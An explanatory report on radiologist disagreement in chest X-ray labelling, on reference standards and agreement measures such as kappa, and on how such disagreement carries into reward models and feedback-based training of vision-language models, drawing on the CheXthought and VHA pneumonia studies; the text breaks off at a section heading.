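# Annotator disagreement about what an image shows, and its effect on models trained from feedback

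## How images are read, how agreement is measured, and how feedback trains a model

Annotator disagreement occurs when people give the same item different labels. In medical imaging, the item may be an X-ray, a scan or a photograph of the skin or retina, and the people labelling it are readers, clinicians who interpret medical images. Developers use readers' labels to train and test AI models. They also train models on the judgements of raters, who compare or score a model's outputs. Some of these models are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. When people disagree about a fact in an image, developers still have to choose what to use as the correct answer in training.

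### One film, four ways to disagree

Three radiologists separately read a chest X-ray from a hospital group in India, and most of them reported no airspace opacity, meaning no pale patch where fluid or cells have filled the air spaces of the lung. They then exchanged anonymous written comments and agreed that the X-ray showed a consolidation in the left mid-lung, an opacity that doctors look for when they suspect pneumonia. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021) includes the X-ray as one of its examples of a panel that changed its mind.

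The readers who first answered no could have had different reasons. They may not have noticed the patch, which would be a detection difference. They may have noticed it but called it something else, such as oedema (fluid leaking into the lung, often because of heart failure), which would be a definition difference. Or they may have seen a faint density and thought it might be consolidation, but not felt sure enough to report it, which would be a threshold difference. Duggan and colleagues sort the disagreements over their 1,100 films in this way, but use "classification" for what this report calls definition.

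Sorting the disputes is useful because the types behave differently once readers talk. Disputes about broken ribs are almost entirely about detection. If one reader had marked a fracture, the others generally accepted it as soon as they looked again, and in the panel whose discussions Duggan and colleagues trace in detail, every contested fracture ended as "present". Definition disputes in the same panel had more varied outcomes. Its readers had split between opacity and oedema on 51 films, and discussion ended with opacity on 20, oedema on 11, both on 15 and neither on 5. Threshold disputes tended to last longer than detection disputes. In preliminary data, readers had disagreed so much about "mild" versus "no" oedema that the team decided to count only oedema of at least moderate degree. One argument over an enlarged heart did end quickly, because the dissenting reader convinced the others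 by measuring the heart's width against the chest's.

The fourth source is taste, which matters when people judge written answers. Suppose two radiologists agree about the consolidation, and a model offers them two reports that both mention it. One radiologist prefers the single-line report, and the other the report that lists alternative diagnoses. Readers certainly express themselves differently. In *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026), 501 radiologists and trainees reasoned aloud over chest X-rays, and two readers' accounts of the same film had an average similarity of only 0.35 on a scale where identical texts score 1. Some of that gap must come from different findings, but Sharma and colleagues also point to differences in order, level of detail and style.

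Facts about the patient's chest can help settle disagreements between readers of a chest image, but not disputes over taste. A CT scan, which shows the lung in cross-section, could show whether there is a patch and whether a doubtful density is real. Once readers agree on what "consolidation" covers, the image can often settle a dispute that began over the definition. Disagreement over how sure a reader must be before reporting a finding is harder to settle, because the answer also depends on how harmful a miss or a false alarm would be. Even then, the readers disagree about whether to assert something that is either true or false of the image, whereas two people with opposite tastes can both be right.

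### Ground truth and reference standard

The ground truth is whether the patient actually had a consolidation in the left mid-lung, regardless of whether anyone has established it. Studies and training runs instead use a reference standard, which is a label produced by a stated procedure and treated as correct.

Machine-learning papers often use "ground truth" to mean the label itself. In *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024) urge researchers to avoid the term because it suggests that somebody knows the absolute truth. In *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies*, Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues (2016) define the reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present, and keep "gold standard" for a method that makes no errors.

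*Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging* distinguishes a discrepancy between two readers from an error, because a reading is an error only if it is wrong by a suitable standard. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* attributes about 60 to 80% of reporting errors to misses, while Sharma and colleagues trace most of the disagreement among their readers to unclear labels. Both claims can be true, since the first is about errors and the second is about discrepancies.

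Four kinds of reference standard are common. The cheapest is the clinical report that one radiologist wrote at the time. That radiologist usually knew the patient's history, which helps, but the report is still one person's reading, and somebody has to turn its prose into labels. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) compared labels from reports with labels that radiologists gave the same 650 films without seeing the reports. Across 12 kinds of finding, the radiologists marked 794 positives on the images, of which 469 (59%) were negative in the report labels. Of the 618 positives in the report labels, 245 were negative in the radiologists' image labels. The radiologist who settled the disputes over the images attributed many of them to missing history. Without knowing why the patient came in, for example, readers may differ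 over whether to use the broad term "lung opacity" or the narrower "consolidation".

The next option is a majority vote among several readers. For *Ran Score* (2026), six thoracic radiologists labelled radiology reports independently, a label needed votes from four of the six, and the team excluded uncertain cases. *Ran Score* presents the result as preserving the variability of clinical practice, because nobody harmonised the readings. That is a fair description of the six separate readings but not of the final label, which is the same whether the vote was four to two or six to none. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) objects to voting for this reason and favours soft labels, which record a probability for each possible answer.

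In adjudication, readers review a contested case again, usually discussing it until they agree. But a different panel can reach a different verdict. Duggan and colleagues had two panels work separately, and the panels reached opposite verdicts on one film with a possible pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall).

The last option is to use evidence from outside the image. Patients with a suspicious lesion may have a biopsy, while those without one may only have follow-up, and EQUATOR Network's *Index test & Reference standard* warns that using different standards for different patients can bias a study. Outside evidence is also not always decisive. *The problem with the 'truth'* describes the known limits of surgery and tissue examination, the traditional standard for endometriosis. For suspected pneumonia, *Organizational Benefits of Ultra-Low-Dose Chest CT Compared to Chest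 Radiography* reports that imaging findings matched the findings at discharge in 68.7% of patients who had an X-ray and 88% of those who had a low-dose CT. The comparison was retrospective, and doctors presumably relied partly on the images for the discharge diagnosis, so the imaging and discharge findings are not independent. Duggan and colleagues had no CT scans to check their panels against. The finding of consolidation in the opening film is therefore also a reference standard, and the two radiologists' first answer may have been correct.

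The choice of reference standard can change a study's conclusion. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 high-school students to judge 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, with and without a deliberately imperfect AI assistant. Scored against the labels in a public repository, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the assistant, a statistically significant gain. One radiologist and two trainees then regraded the X-rays and found 23 of them indeterminate. Scored against the new grades for the remaining 27, the same student decisions showed a gain from 78.4% to 80.8%, which chance could explain. But dropping nearly half the X-rays makes any real effect harder to detect, and the new graders agreed poorly with one another before they discussed the images, so there is little basis for calling the second result the correct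 one.

### Measuring accuracy and agreement

Sensitivity and specificity compare a reader, or a classifier, with a reference standard. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the reader calls positive, and specificity is the share of non-cases that the reader calls negative. A reader who starts reporting every faint density will gain sensitivity and lose specificity, even though their ability to see abnormalities hasn't changed.

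Many classifiers produce a score instead of a yes or no, and researchers often report their AUC, the probability that a random true case gets a higher score than a random non-case. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC does not depend on the threshold, but it depends on the reference standard as much as sensitivity does. The models that Fytas and colleagues tested had an average AUC of 0.77 for consolidation against the labels from images and 0.71 against the labels from reports. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the fine-tuned vision-language models ranked in nearly unrelated orders under the two standards (a rank correlation of about 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order), so a hospital's choice of the best model could depend on which labels it used.

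Kappa compares readers with each other, so it needs no reference standard. Suppose two readers look at 100 films for pneumonia:

| | Reader 2: pneumonia | Reader 2: no pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Reader 1: pneumonia | 6 | 4 |
| Reader 1: no pneumonia | 4 | 86 |

They agree on 6 + 86 = 92 films, so the observed agreement is 0.92. That sounds excellent. But each reader calls only 10 films in 100 positive, and two people who handed out positives at random at that rate would agree most of the time anyway. They would both say yes on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the films and both say no on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, for a chance agreement of 0.82. Kappa is the part of the possible improvement over chance that the readers achieve:

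kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

The many easy negatives had hidden the readers' disagreement over which films showed pneumonia. At least one reader saw pneumonia on 14 films, but both saw it on only 6 of those. The two readers made 20 positive calls, and the other reader agreed with 12 of them (60%).

Real readers show a similar pattern. Fischer, Knüsli and colleagues (2023), in *Pulse Oximetry as an Aid to Rule Out Pneumonia*, had two experienced radiologists read the films of 107 Swiss patients with suspected pneumonia. The radiologists agreed on 85% of films, with a kappa of 0.52. Agreement was 91% on negative cases and 60% on positive ones.

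Percentage agreement and kappa can rank findings in opposite orders. Navuluri, Kipchirchir and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician and radiologist chest radiography interpretation variability in a high-TB-burden setting*, compared three readings of 240 films from a Kenyan hospital. Agreement on lung cavities was 82%, with a kappa of only 0.31. Agreement on infiltrates, a loose term for abnormal densities in the lung, was lower at 68%, but kappa was higher at 0.51. Kappa depends on how common the finding is. If the two readers in the table had both said yes on 46 films and both said no on 46, with the same eight disagreements, the observed agreement would still be 0.92 but kappa would be 0.84. This makes it risky to compare kappas across collections with different shares of sick patients.

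Kappa also does not show which reader is right. If a researcher takes Reader 1 as the reference standard, Reader 2 has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of about 96%. If Reader 2 is the standard instead, Reader 1 gets the same figures. Either way, all eight disagreements count as errors by the reader who is not the standard. If both readers overlook the same patch, the film counts as agreement. No measure of agreement can detect this kind of shared error, in which readers make the same mistake.

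### From raters' choices to a trained model

Training on human judgements is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the standard version in three stages. First, developers train a model on good answers that people have written. This produces the initial policy. A policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output.

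Next come the raters. The policy produces two outputs for the same prompt, say two reports on one chest X-ray, and a rater picks the better one. From many such choices developers fit a reward model, a second model that gives each output a score r. The fit usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring output A to output B depends only on the difference between their scores:

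P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead gives 0.73, and a two-point lead gives 0.88. Fitting means adjusting the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses the same curve with an extra factor for how consistently the human picks the better option.

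One rater may pick report A because B overlooked the consolidation, and another because A is shorter, but both choices are recorded as "A over B". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that a pairwise choice may also hide how strongly the rater felt. If developers keep every vote, a split pulls the two scores together, whereas a majority label removes the split before the fitting begins. Even when every vote is kept, the formula treats a split only as a sign that the outputs are close in quality. That suits a near-tie in taste, but not a pair in which one report is right about the lung and half the raters missed the patch. This problem follows from the form of the model, but how much damage it does in practice is an empirical question.

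In the third stage, developers adjust the policy to maximise the average of r − β × KL, where r is the reward model's score, KL measures how far the policy has drifted from its starting point, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. The best possible policy under this objective multiplies the starting odds of A against B by exp((rA − rB)/β). If raters prefer A 62% of the time, the fitted gap rA − rB is about 0.5. With β at 0.1, the factor is exp(5), or roughly 148, so a policy that began equally likely to produce either output would end up producing A about 148 times for every B. Real training may stop well short of this optimum, but it pushes the policy in the same direction. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns more generally that small errors in combining raters' preferences can grow large during policy optimisation. Some newer methods skip the separate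 reward model and fit the policy directly to the same records of raters' preferences; *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) names Direct Preference Optimization as the best known of them.

### Training against an answer key

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses no raters during scoring. Developers assemble questions with stored answers or with an automatic check, such as a set of tests for a computer program. The policy attempts each question, usually several times, and a program compares the final answer with the stored one or runs the check. An attempt that passes earns a reward, typically 1, and one that fails earns 0. Training then makes the rewarded attempts more likely.

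The answer key for a sum is as reliable as the arithmetic behind it, but the key for an X-ray is a reference standard and has the limitations of one. If developers had built a key from the first votes on the opening film, it would list "no opacity", and a model that answered "consolidation" would receive no reward. The same answer would receive full reward under a key built from the discussion. In either case, the reward would not show that three radiologists had disagreed about the film.

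So a disagreement can disappear when a reader turns a doubt into a yes or no, when a vote or discussion turns several readings into one label, when a single choice replaces a rater's reasons, or when the policy exploits a small gap in scores. It need not disappear at every step. A soft label, for example, would preserve the split on the opening film for one more step. Medical studies have measured the disagreement with some care, and training experiments have measured how altered feedback affects a model. Few studies do both, so any argument that links the radiologists' split to a trained policy's behaviour nearly always relies on some inference.

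## Chest X-rays read by 501 radiologists

Research on disagreement between readers began with tuberculosis. In 1947 Carl Birkelo and colleagues compared four ways of photographing the chest to find the best one for mass screening in the United States. Five doctors read the films of more than a thousand people, and the results varied more between doctors than between techniques. The doctors also changed many of their answers when they read the same films again. Jacob Yerushalmy, the project's statistician, described the readers' errors in terms of sensitivity and specificity, and in 1949 the radiologist Henry Garland presented the results to other radiologists. Jacob Cohen introduced kappa for two readers in 1960, and Joseph Fleiss extended it to larger groups in 1971.

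Sharma and colleagues released CheXthought in April 2026. It is far larger than those early studies, with 103,592 spoken readings of 50,312 chest X-rays by 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries. The X-rays come from a Stanford collection that *CheXpert* (2019) introduced. *CheXpert* also introduced a program that searches written reports for 14 observations, and CheXthought uses the same 14 labels.

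### From speech to kappa

The project recruited readers with an open letter, *Global Dataset Project from Stanford Radiology & RSNA* (Sharma, 2025), offering authorship to anyone who finished 100 films. It estimated that this would take two to three hours, or about 70 to 110 seconds per film. Readers dictated their reasoning and traced the path of their gaze with a cursor.

The platform made the original hospital report available after about two minutes. Readers who kept to the estimated pace would have finished before then, but slower readers could look at it. Readers who received several films of one patient had also seen the reports on the earlier films. Two people with access to the same report will tend to agree because of it, so the kappas may be somewhat too high.

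To compare the readings, Sharma and colleagues mapped 42 terms from the narrations onto the 14 labels. For example, "nodule", "mass" and "granuloma" all became "lung lesion". Each reading then got a yes for every label explicitly identified as present in the narration, and a no for the rest.

The kappa calculation covers 47,297 readings of 22,712 films, so at least nine films in ten had exactly two readings. Fleiss's kappa takes the share of reader pairs that agree on each film, averages it across films, and then corrects for chance agreement. Sharma and colleagues calculated it separately for each finding. The table gives nine of the 14 results, with the number of mentions in the whole collection and the share of readings that repeated a finding from the original report.

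| Finding | Kappa between readers | Repeated the report's finding | Mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.92 | 55.4% | 1,823 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 0.90 | 82.5% | 22,347 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.89 | 74.1% | 34,943 |
| Fracture | 0.70 | 46.8% | 892 |
| Consolidation | 0.61 | 41.9% | 2,419 |
| Lung lesion | 0.60 | 30.0% | 347 |
| Lung opacity | 0.44 | 70.9% | 3,987 |
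| Pneumonia | 0.30 | 37.4% | 1,258 |
| "Pleural other" (changes to the lung's lining besides fluid or air) | 0.23 | 20.2% | 284 |

For a rare finding, kappa is roughly the chance that a second reader reports the finding when the first reader has. When one reader reported a pneumothorax, a second reader of the same film also reported it about nine times in ten, compared with about three times in ten for pneumonia.

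Agreement rose modestly with experience. Over all 14 labels, kappa was 0.68 among the most junior residents, between 0.73 and 0.75 among later residents and fellows, and 0.79 among attending radiologists, who have finished their training. In a second analysis in the same paper, which paired readers by training level, agreement was 0.503 among the junior residents and 0.735 among the attendings. Attendings agreed more in both analyses, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the two seem to make the same comparison and give different figures.

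### When a reader doesn't mention a finding

The labels mark a finding as a no both when a reader ruled it out ("no effusion") and when the reader never mentioned it. This loses information. The narrations often make the distinction because the instructions asked readers to describe normal structures as well as abnormal ones.

*Boosting the rule-out accuracy of deep disease detection using class weight modifiers* (2019) points out that when a report doesn't mention a finding, the finding may be absent, or the radiologist may have missed it or thought it not worth mentioning. Omissions are common in hospital reports. Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, compared CheXpert reports with radiologists' readings of the images. The radiologists saw an enlarged heart on 32 films, and the reports didn't mention it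 for 14 of them (43.8%). The reports also left out 21 of 55 cases of atelectasis and 16 of 142 cases of pleural effusion. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute such omissions to workflow and priorities, although some could reflect disagreement about whether a heart was enlarged. CheXthought's readers had a separate field for each part of the reading, so they may have omitted less.

Treating an unmentioned finding as absent can lower kappa. Suppose 100 of 1,000 films show a small atelectasis, and two readers notice it every time, but each independently mentions it on only half of those films. Both readers will mention it on about 25 films, and only one will on about 50. Kappa is then 0.47, although the readers never disagreed about what a film showed.

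Counting silence as a no can also raise kappa. In the earlier table of two readers and 100 films, kappa was 0.56. Suppose that on the 8 films where the readers split, one said there was pneumonia and the other said there wasn't, but that both denied it aloud on only 6 of the 86 films where neither reported it. On the other 80, at least one reader said nothing about pneumonia. Leaving out those 80 films would cut kappa to 0.20. Which effect is larger in CheXthought depends on how many of the no labels were spoken denials. *CLEAR* (2025), a framework for evaluating radiology reports, avoids the problem by having radiologists choose a label for each condition and record separately whether the report mentions it.

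### Are unclear labels to blame?

Sharma and colleagues conclude that disagreement comes mainly from ambiguous labels rather than rare findings. Their best evidence is a comparison of two rare labels. Fractures, which look distinctive, have a kappa of 0.70, while "pleural other", which combines thickening, plaques, calcification and scarring, has a kappa of only 0.23. Pneumonia and "enlarged cardiomediastinum" (a widened central shadow, kappa 0.36) are also loosely defined and have low agreement.

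This is good evidence that rarity isn't the whole explanation. It is weaker evidence that the radiologists used different definitions, because differences in detection or threshold could produce the same pattern. All three kinds of difference are recorded as a "no" for pneumonia. Distinguishing skill from threshold requires further evidence, such as what later happened to the patients.

Some of the ambiguity may also come from the mapping. It assigns only pleural thickening to "pleural other", so a reader who described a plaque might get no credit for that label. "Consolidation" and "lung opacity" are separate labels, so if one reader calls a patch a consolidation and another calls it an opacity, they can count as disagreeing twice about a patch that both saw. These are differences in definition, but a better mapping could remove some of them without changing what the readers said.

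The low-kappa labels also account for fewer disagreements than their kappas suggest, because readers seldom use them. If readers apply a label in a share p of readings, the expected share of reader pairs that split on it is (1 − kappa) × 2p(1 − p). Readers chose "no finding" 37,637 times, with a kappa of 0.71, which gives about 13 split pairs in every 100. Lung opacity, pneumonia, enlarged cardiomediastinum and "pleural other" together give about 12. This rough calculation assumes that the films read by several radiologists resemble the whole collection, but it suggests that readers disagreed most often about whether a film showed anything abnormal. Some of those disagreements may be about whether a trivial change counts as a finding, but missed findings and differences in caution are at least as plausible.

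*COVID-19 pneumonia chest radiographic severity score* (van Assen, Zandehshahvar and colleagues, 2022) tested more directly whether readers still disagree when given clear definitions. Six experienced radiologists graded 1,208 chest X-rays from patients with COVID-19 as normal, mild, moderate or severe. They had several examples of each grade and written definitions based on how much of the worse lung was affected, with cut-offs at 25% and 50%. All six chose the same grade for only 220 X-rays (18%), and for only 13 of the 305 with a median grade of moderate.

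Six readers will be unanimous less often than two, so the 18% can't be compared with CheXthought's figures. But two of the radiologists tended to grade higher than their colleagues and two lower, so they seem to have used different thresholds despite the written definitions. One radiologist regraded every film four months later and changed the grade on 31% of them. Grading severity is a different task from naming a finding, and the definitions here were about as clear as a radiologist could hope for.

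The Kenyan study by Navuluri and colleagues also avoids the problem of silence, since its readers answered a question about each finding on a form. Two American lung physicians working together gave one reading, an American radiologist gave the second and a Kenyan radiologist gave the third. All had training on the form, and none saw clinical information or the other readings. Kappa was 0.68 for pneumothorax, 0.60 for pleural effusion and 0.59 for an enlarged heart shadow, against roughly 0.9 for all three in CheXthought.

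Several things could explain the gap. The Kenyan readers worked from tablet photographs of films on a light box, and they had no original report to consult. They could also answer "possible" as well as yes or no, which gave them more ways to disagree. The lowest kappa in the study, 0.16, was for adenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes). The term is not especially vague, but enlarged nodes are hard to see among the overlapping shadows in the middle of the chest, so differences in detection and threshold probably explain much of the disagreement.

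### The original report as the standard

Sharma and colleagues also compared each reading with the original hospital report. They sometimes call agreement with the report "accuracy", though they acknowledge that the report may be wrong. Judged against the report, readers failed to name pneumonia in 62.6% of the readings where the report did, and a lung lesion in 70%. If the new readings were the standard instead, many of the hospital's pneumonias and lesions would look like false alarms. Rewarding a model for matching the report would treat the report as correct in every disagreement.

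Readers agreed with one another almost perfectly on pneumothorax (kappa 0.92), but when the original report listed one, only 55.4% of readings did too. The hospital radiologist may have known about a recent procedure or compared the film with an earlier one. If the reports were right, the new readers often made the same error.

The label may also misrepresent the report. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, show a report that lists a check for pneumonia as the reason for the X-ray and concludes that there is no sign of it, but the CheXpert program labelled the film as pneumonia. Even without such a mistake, labels based on reports can differ from labels based on images. In *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019), one group of radiologists labelled 1,000 X-ray studies from the images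 and another group did so from the reports. In 194 cases, the report described an abnormality but the group reading the images found none.

Patient history seems to explain less of the mismatch than one might expect. On 25,666 films, at least one reader mentioned the history aloud and at least one did not. Those who mentioned it matched the report only 1.38 percentage points more often. They matched it better on 29.4% of these films and worse on 26.7%. Readers can use the history without mentioning it, though, so this comparison probably understates the history's effect.

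The choice of standard changes which readers look best. Attendings agreed with one another more than any other group did, but they matched the original reports least, at 61.4%, while fellows matched them most, at 71.2%. If the reports were treated as ground truth, attendings would appear less accurate than fellows, who are still in training.

Confidence was also a weak guide to whether a reading matched the report. Sharma and colleagues classed a reading as uncertain if it contained phrases like "may" or "cannot exclude". In 23.0% of all readings the reader was confident and contradicted the report, and in 22.7% the reader hedged and agreed with it. About 61% of readings contained a hedge, so confident readings matched the report about 42% of the time and hedged ones about 37%. Either hedging is mostly a habit of speech, or the reports are a poor test of when a reader should be confident.

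The team then trained copies of one vision-language model on the same films, using the original reports for one copy and the spoken readings for another. On 600 films from two other collections, the copy trained on reports was 50.5% accurate and the copy trained on readings was 52.3% accurate, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. A third copy, trained on both the readings and the cursor positions, reached 62.7%. Rafferty and Rajan explain that the labels in both collections were extracted automatically from reports. The experiment therefore measures how well each model reproduces these labels, and it can't show whether the spoken readings taught a model more about what was in the chest.

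### Predicting disagreement from the image

Sharma and colleagues also tried to predict disagreement from the film itself. For each film and finding, they computed the proportion of readers who disagreed about whether the finding was present. They then took the model trained on readings and cursor positions, fine-tuned it to predict these proportions, and tested it on 300 held-out films. The average disagreement was 31.8%, and the model predicted 36.0%.

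Matching an average is a weak test of the predictions, which Sharma and colleagues describe as closely aligned with the observed rates. A model that predicted 36% for every film would have matched the average just as well, but it could not have identified the disputed films.

Over the nine findings in the comparison, the model's predictions of disagreement were off by 6.1 percentage points on average, while predicting 36% for every finding would have been off by 4.5. The model predicted the most disagreement for "no finding", at 39.2%, but readers disagreed least about that label, at 26.4%. The model may still be able to rank films by how disputed they are, but showing that would require a film-by-film measure, such as an AUC for distinguishing films that readers disagreed on from those they read unanimously.

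The disagreement rates are hard to reconcile with the kappas. Readers disagreed about pneumothorax in 37.6% of cases in the test set, the highest rate of the nine findings. But a kappa of 0.92 implies that two readers would disagree about well under 1% of all films, and about only about 15% of the films where at least one reported a pneumothorax. The 300 test films may have been unusually hard to agree on, or the two analyses may have counted disagreement differently.

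The team made a similar comparison with three AI models (GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and MedGemma 1.5) on 604 films from other collections. The models disagreed with one another on whether a film was normal 24.4% of the time, and with the human readings 44.1% of the time. A developer who took agreement between models as a sign that a label was reliable would have missed much of the models' disagreement with the human readings.

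## Pneumonia diagnoses in veterans' hospitals: skill and caution

A radiologist who reports more pneumonia than a colleague may be better at seeing it, worse at ruling it out, or willing to diagnose it on less evidence. CheXthought can't separate these explanations because it records only what readers said. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (2021), the economists Chan, Gentzkow and Yu also had records of what happened to the patients afterwards. They studied emergency departments of the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals for US veterans, to find out how much of the variation between radiologists came from skill and how much from caution. Caution here means the weight a radiologist puts on avoiding a miss rather than a false alarm.

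The study started with about 5.5 million chest X-rays from 1999 to 2015. Excluding repeat X-rays, incomplete records and radiologists with very few cases left 4,663,840 X-rays and 3,199 radiologists. The study was later published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*. *Missed diagnoses*, a summary of the published article by SIEPR, the authors' institute at Stanford, gives the number of X-rays analysed as 4.67 million.

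### Patients assigned almost at random

Comparing radiologists' diagnosis rates is fair only if their patients are alike. In these emergency departments, an X-ray usually went to whichever radiologist was on call when a doctor ordered it. Among patients who arrived at the same hospital at similar times, the choice of radiologist was therefore more or less random. Chan and colleagues adjusted for hospital group, hour, weekday and month.

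They tested this assumption with 77 characteristics of the patients and the X-ray orders, including age, earlier illnesses, temperature and white blood cell count. Together these strongly predicted whether a patient would be diagnosed with pneumonia, but they were very weak predictors of whether the patient's radiologist diagnosed it often. A small imbalance remained, so the team repeated the analysis in 44 of the 104 hospital groups, where it found no significant age differences between the radiologists' patients and the other characteristics were also close to balanced.

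A patient counted as diagnosed if the records showed pneumonia within 12 hours of the X-ray order. If they didn't, but a VHA doctor diagnosed pneumonia during the next ten days, the patient counted as a possible miss. The reasoning is that patients whose pneumonia needs treatment will usually get worse without it and come back.

Some of those patients will have caught pneumonia after the X-ray, or had it at too early a stage for anyone to see. Chan and colleagues estimate that this happened to 2.6% of the undiagnosed patients who had no visible pneumonia at the first visit. Combined with their other estimates, this accounts for roughly seven in ten of the later diagnoses. They apply the same percentage to every radiologist, so it shouldn't create differences between radiologists. The researchers also set aside a third of the X-rays as having almost no chance of pneumonia, such as those ordered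 for a broken rib.

### More diagnoses and more misses

Among the remaining patients, moving from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a pneumonia diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Miss rates range from 0.2% at the 10th percentile to 1.8% at the 90th. These are shares of all the remaining patients, only about 5% of whom had pneumonia by the team's estimate, so the difference is much larger as a share of pneumonia cases.

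If the radiologists were equally skilled, those who diagnosed pneumonia more often should have missed fewer cases. An extra diagnosis is either correct, which means one fewer missed case, or a false alarm, which doesn't change the number missed. A hundred extra diagnoses could therefore prevent between 0 and 100 misses, but couldn't add any.

In the VHA records, radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases, with about 29 extra misses for every hundred extra diagnoses. In the 44 better-balanced hospital groups, the figure was 34. Patients' characteristics alone predicted only about 10 extra misses in the full sample and 2 in the balanced one, which suggests that the pattern did not arise mainly because sicker patients went to the radiologists who diagnosed more. The team also tried 1,024 combinations of adjustments for these characteristics, and none brought the result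 close to zero.

The result probably means that the radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia most often were, on the whole, worse at telling who had it. The other reading, that diagnosing and treating pneumonia makes people come back with it, is less plausible.

An invented example makes the argument easier to follow. Suppose that two readers each see 1,000 similar patients, 100 of whom have pneumonia.

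| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonias found | 90 | 80 |
| Pneumonias missed | 10 | 20 |
| False alarms | 20 | 60 |
| Total diagnosed | 110 | 140 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% |
| Specificity | 97.8% | 93.3% |

Reader A finds 90 pneumonias with 20 false alarms. Reader B finds 80 with 60 false alarms, so B diagnoses 30 more patients than A and still misses 10 more pneumonias. B could not match A by being more or less cautious, because B ranks the patients less accurately and moving the threshold for a diagnosis doesn't change the ranking. With a lower threshold, B might find more pneumonias but would still have at least 60 false alarms. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but B would find at most 80 pneumonias.

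A third reader, C, also diagnoses 140 patients, finding 92 of the pneumonias and raising 48 false alarms. C could rank patients exactly as A does but diagnose patients further down the list. B and C have the same diagnosis rate, so a hospital that didn't know which patients were ill might tell both of them to diagnose pneumonia less often.

### A noisy signal and a threshold

Chan and colleagues modeled the decision to estimate how much skill and caution each contribute. Each patient has an underlying severity v that follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The patient has pneumonia if v is above 1.635, which is true of 5.1% of patients. The radiologist sees only a noisy signal w, which follows the same kind of curve. The radiologist's skill is α, the correlation between w and v. The signal would reveal the severity exactly at α = 1 and be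 useless at α = 0.

The radiologist diagnoses pneumonia when w is above a threshold τ. Where to put the threshold depends on β, the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. A diagnosis is worthwhile if the chance of pneumonia, given the signal, is more than 1/(1 + β). This leads to the best threshold for each radiologist:

τ = (1.635 − z√(1 − α²)) / α

Here z is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability β/(1 + β).

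On average, the radiologists behaved as if a miss were 6.71 times as bad as a false alarm, so they should have diagnosed anyone with at least a 13% chance of pneumonia. Their average skill was 0.85, with 0.76 at the 10th percentile and 0.93 at the 90th. With β at 6.71 for both, the formula gives a diagnosis rate of about 11.8% for a radiologist at the 10th percentile and about 9.4% for one at the 90th. The less skilled radiologist can less often be sure that a patient is well, so more patients stay above the 13% line. A higher diagnosis rate may therefore be a reasonable response to a poor signal rather than a sign of a cautious temperament.

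Chan and colleagues then simulated what would happen if every radiologist had average skill but kept their own β. Variation in diagnosis rates fell by 39%, and variation in miss rates by 78%. Giving everyone the same β instead reduced variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and had no significant effect on miss rates. The 39% appears in both the working paper and the published abstract, and SIEPR gives both skill figures. The first draft, from 2019, had 44%, so the share depends somewhat on how they estimated it. The estimate of 6.71 is also imprecise, with a standard error of about 1.7.

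### Why a common guideline may not help

Suppose the hospital tells all its readers to diagnose 11% of patients, as A does. B must then drop 30 of the 140 diagnoses and will start with the least certain. If 6 of those 30 patients have pneumonia, B will have 26 misses and 36 false alarms. If each miss counts as 6.71 false alarms, B's total rises from the equivalent of about 194 false alarms to about 210. The guideline does harm if at least 4 of the 30 patients have pneumonia. If B was already using the 13% cut-off correctly, about 4 or more of them should have it.

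Under the same guideline, reader C stops diagnosing pneumonia in 30 patients, only 2 of whom have it. C's results then match A's, and the cost falls from about 102 to 87. A uniform rule therefore helps when readers differ in caution, but it can make results worse when they differ in skill.

In the VHA simulations, the two effects roughly cancelled out. Chan and colleagues estimate that the best single threshold for everyone would raise misses from 19.4 to 20.0 per 100 pneumonias and lower false alarms from about 127 to 123. The overall loss was 0.2% of the possible gain from perfect diagnosis, with a standard error of 1.5%. That is good evidence that a single threshold would achieve little, but doesn't establish that it would do harm.

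Better information helped more. Bringing the least skilled quarter of radiologists up to the 25th percentile achieved 5.9% of the possible gain, and combining the signals of two radiologists achieved 34.8%. Chan and colleagues treat the second figure as an upper bound because it assumes that the two radiologists' errors are unrelated, and people who work in the same place may be misled by the same things. Adding a second reader to improve a reference standard likewise helps less if both readers tend to overlook the same patches.

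### The false alarms were never observed

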